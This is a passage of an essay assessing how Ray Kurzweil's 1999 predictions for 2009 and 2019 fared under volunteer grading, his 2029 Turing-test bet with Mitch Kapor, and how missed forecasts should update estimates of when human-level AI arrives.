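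Kurzweil was most lenient in interpreting words that describe how common something is. He had predicted that telephone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images, and he graded this correct while acknowledging that most American mobile networks didn't yet offer video calls. His evidence included Apple's FaceTime, which came out in June 2010. In a comment on Armstrong's results, a reader suggested that Kurzweil says "common" when he means that people can buy something, and "typical" when he means that seeing it is no surprise. Many of his grades make sense under those definitions, but few people reading the book in 1999 would have understood the words that way.

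The volunteers' grades have weaknesses too. Armstrong told them not to give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt, and to consider whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing it. That is a good way to test whether a forecast is useful, but it is a demanding standard for truth. Some graders may also not have known what technology existed. The reader who gave 10–20% was going to mark one prediction false until Armstrong linked to an example. Another reader proposed showing volunteers Kurzweil's arguments and counting how many grades changed. This would have measured the problem directly, but Armstrong's published results include no such test.

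Even so, ignorance would have to explain a very large number of grades to close a 44-point gap. Armstrong thought 42% was a respectable result for ten-year predictions, many of them quite specific, but he found Kurzweil's self-assessment poor. A forecaster who believes he was 86% right has little reason to change his methods for later forecasts. Had Kurzweil accepted the 42% figure, he might have noticed that he was better at predicting what technology could do than how many people would use it.

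### The predictions for 2019

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse. The volunteers marked 52% of them plainly false and 12% plainly true. The two they rated most accurate were that an underclass would still be an issue and that privacy would remain a problem despite near-unbreakable encryption. Neither is about how fast technology improves, though Armstrong argued that they weren't obvious in 1999.

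The graders agreed moderately well. With true scored as 1 and false as 5, the standard deviation of their grades for a single prediction averaged 0.97. It would have been 0 if everyone had agreed, about 1.4 if the grades had been spread evenly from 1 to 5, and 2 if half had said true and half false. The graders were unanimous on five predictions, which they all marked false. These concerned virtual reality or long-distance presence, such as a fully convincing virtual sense of touch and telephone calls with three-dimensional images.

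Some statements were too unclear to grade. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the post that recruited the volunteers, quoted a prediction about employees learning on the job and asked what Kurzweil was talking about.

### The date that stayed at 2029

Kurzweil's best-known prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet on the prediction, with the money and interest going to a foundation of the winner's choice. In 2010 a dozen of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were running late by his own account, but he still gave 2029 as the date for the Turing test and called it one of his key and consistent predictions.

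Kurzweil had also prepared a defence in case no computer passed the test by 2029. In a film he was making, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepted that Kapor would then win the money, but said that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", since Kapor was implying that he was off by centuries. This is the "off on timing" defence that Tetlock heard from his experts. It is a good defence against an opponent who expects the test to take centuries, but it would not help against someone who had forecast 2034. Kurzweil didn't say how late the computer could be before his vision would be wrong.

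By one reading, Kurzweil's 2029 date was too cautious, because GPT-4.5 passed a version of the Turing test in 2025. That result doesn't settle his bet, which has its own elaborate rules, and the forecasters of 2026 mostly have a harder milestone in mind. In November, the AI 2027 team gave roughly even odds of AI matching top experts before 2028. Compared with that forecast, 2029 is no longer an aggressive date even for the harder milestone, though forecasters who expect a wait of decades still think it much too early. If AGI arrives around 2029, the date Kurzweil gave in 2002 will have been far closer than the 2070 or so that Kokotajlo favoured in 2018.

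Kurzweil could be wrong about many intermediate predictions and still be roughly right about the eventual outcome. After the 2019 grades came out, one reader gave a 15% chance that he was basically right but ten years early, and a 25% chance that he was basically right but everything took twice as long as he thought. For his 2029 date, thirty years after the book, the first would mean 2039 and the second 2059. Both assume that every technology is late by the same rule, but the grades don't fit that assumption, since predictions about virtual reality did worst. Another reader noted in 2020 that Kurzweil's software forecasts had held up better than those about hardware and biology, and that usable speech recognition and translation had arrived only in the previous few years.

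A missed prediction should shift the forecast date for human-level AI more when the two are closely connected. Suppose someone gives human-level AI by 2029 a 50% chance, and thinks virtual reality had an 80% chance of disappointing if AI was on schedule and a 90% chance if it wasn't. Virtual reality's failure then lowers their estimate only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 47%. If speech recognition had still been useless in 2019, and they had given that a 20% chance if AI was on schedule and a 60% chance if it wasn't, their estimate would have fallen to 25%.

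Getting the 2029 date right wouldn't show that Kurzweil had understood how AI would develop. He expected researchers to scan the brain and build its methods into machines, and in 2010 he cited a project that aimed to simulate a human-scale neocortex by 2018. The systems that made 2029 look plausible came mainly from training large neural networks on vast amounts of text. Their success supports his bet on growing computing power much more than his account of what researchers would do with it. One date is also easier to get right by luck than 105 statements. Anyone who used the book to decide what to build or buy for 2019 was relying on those statements, and two-thirds of the volunteers' grades for them were false or weakly false.
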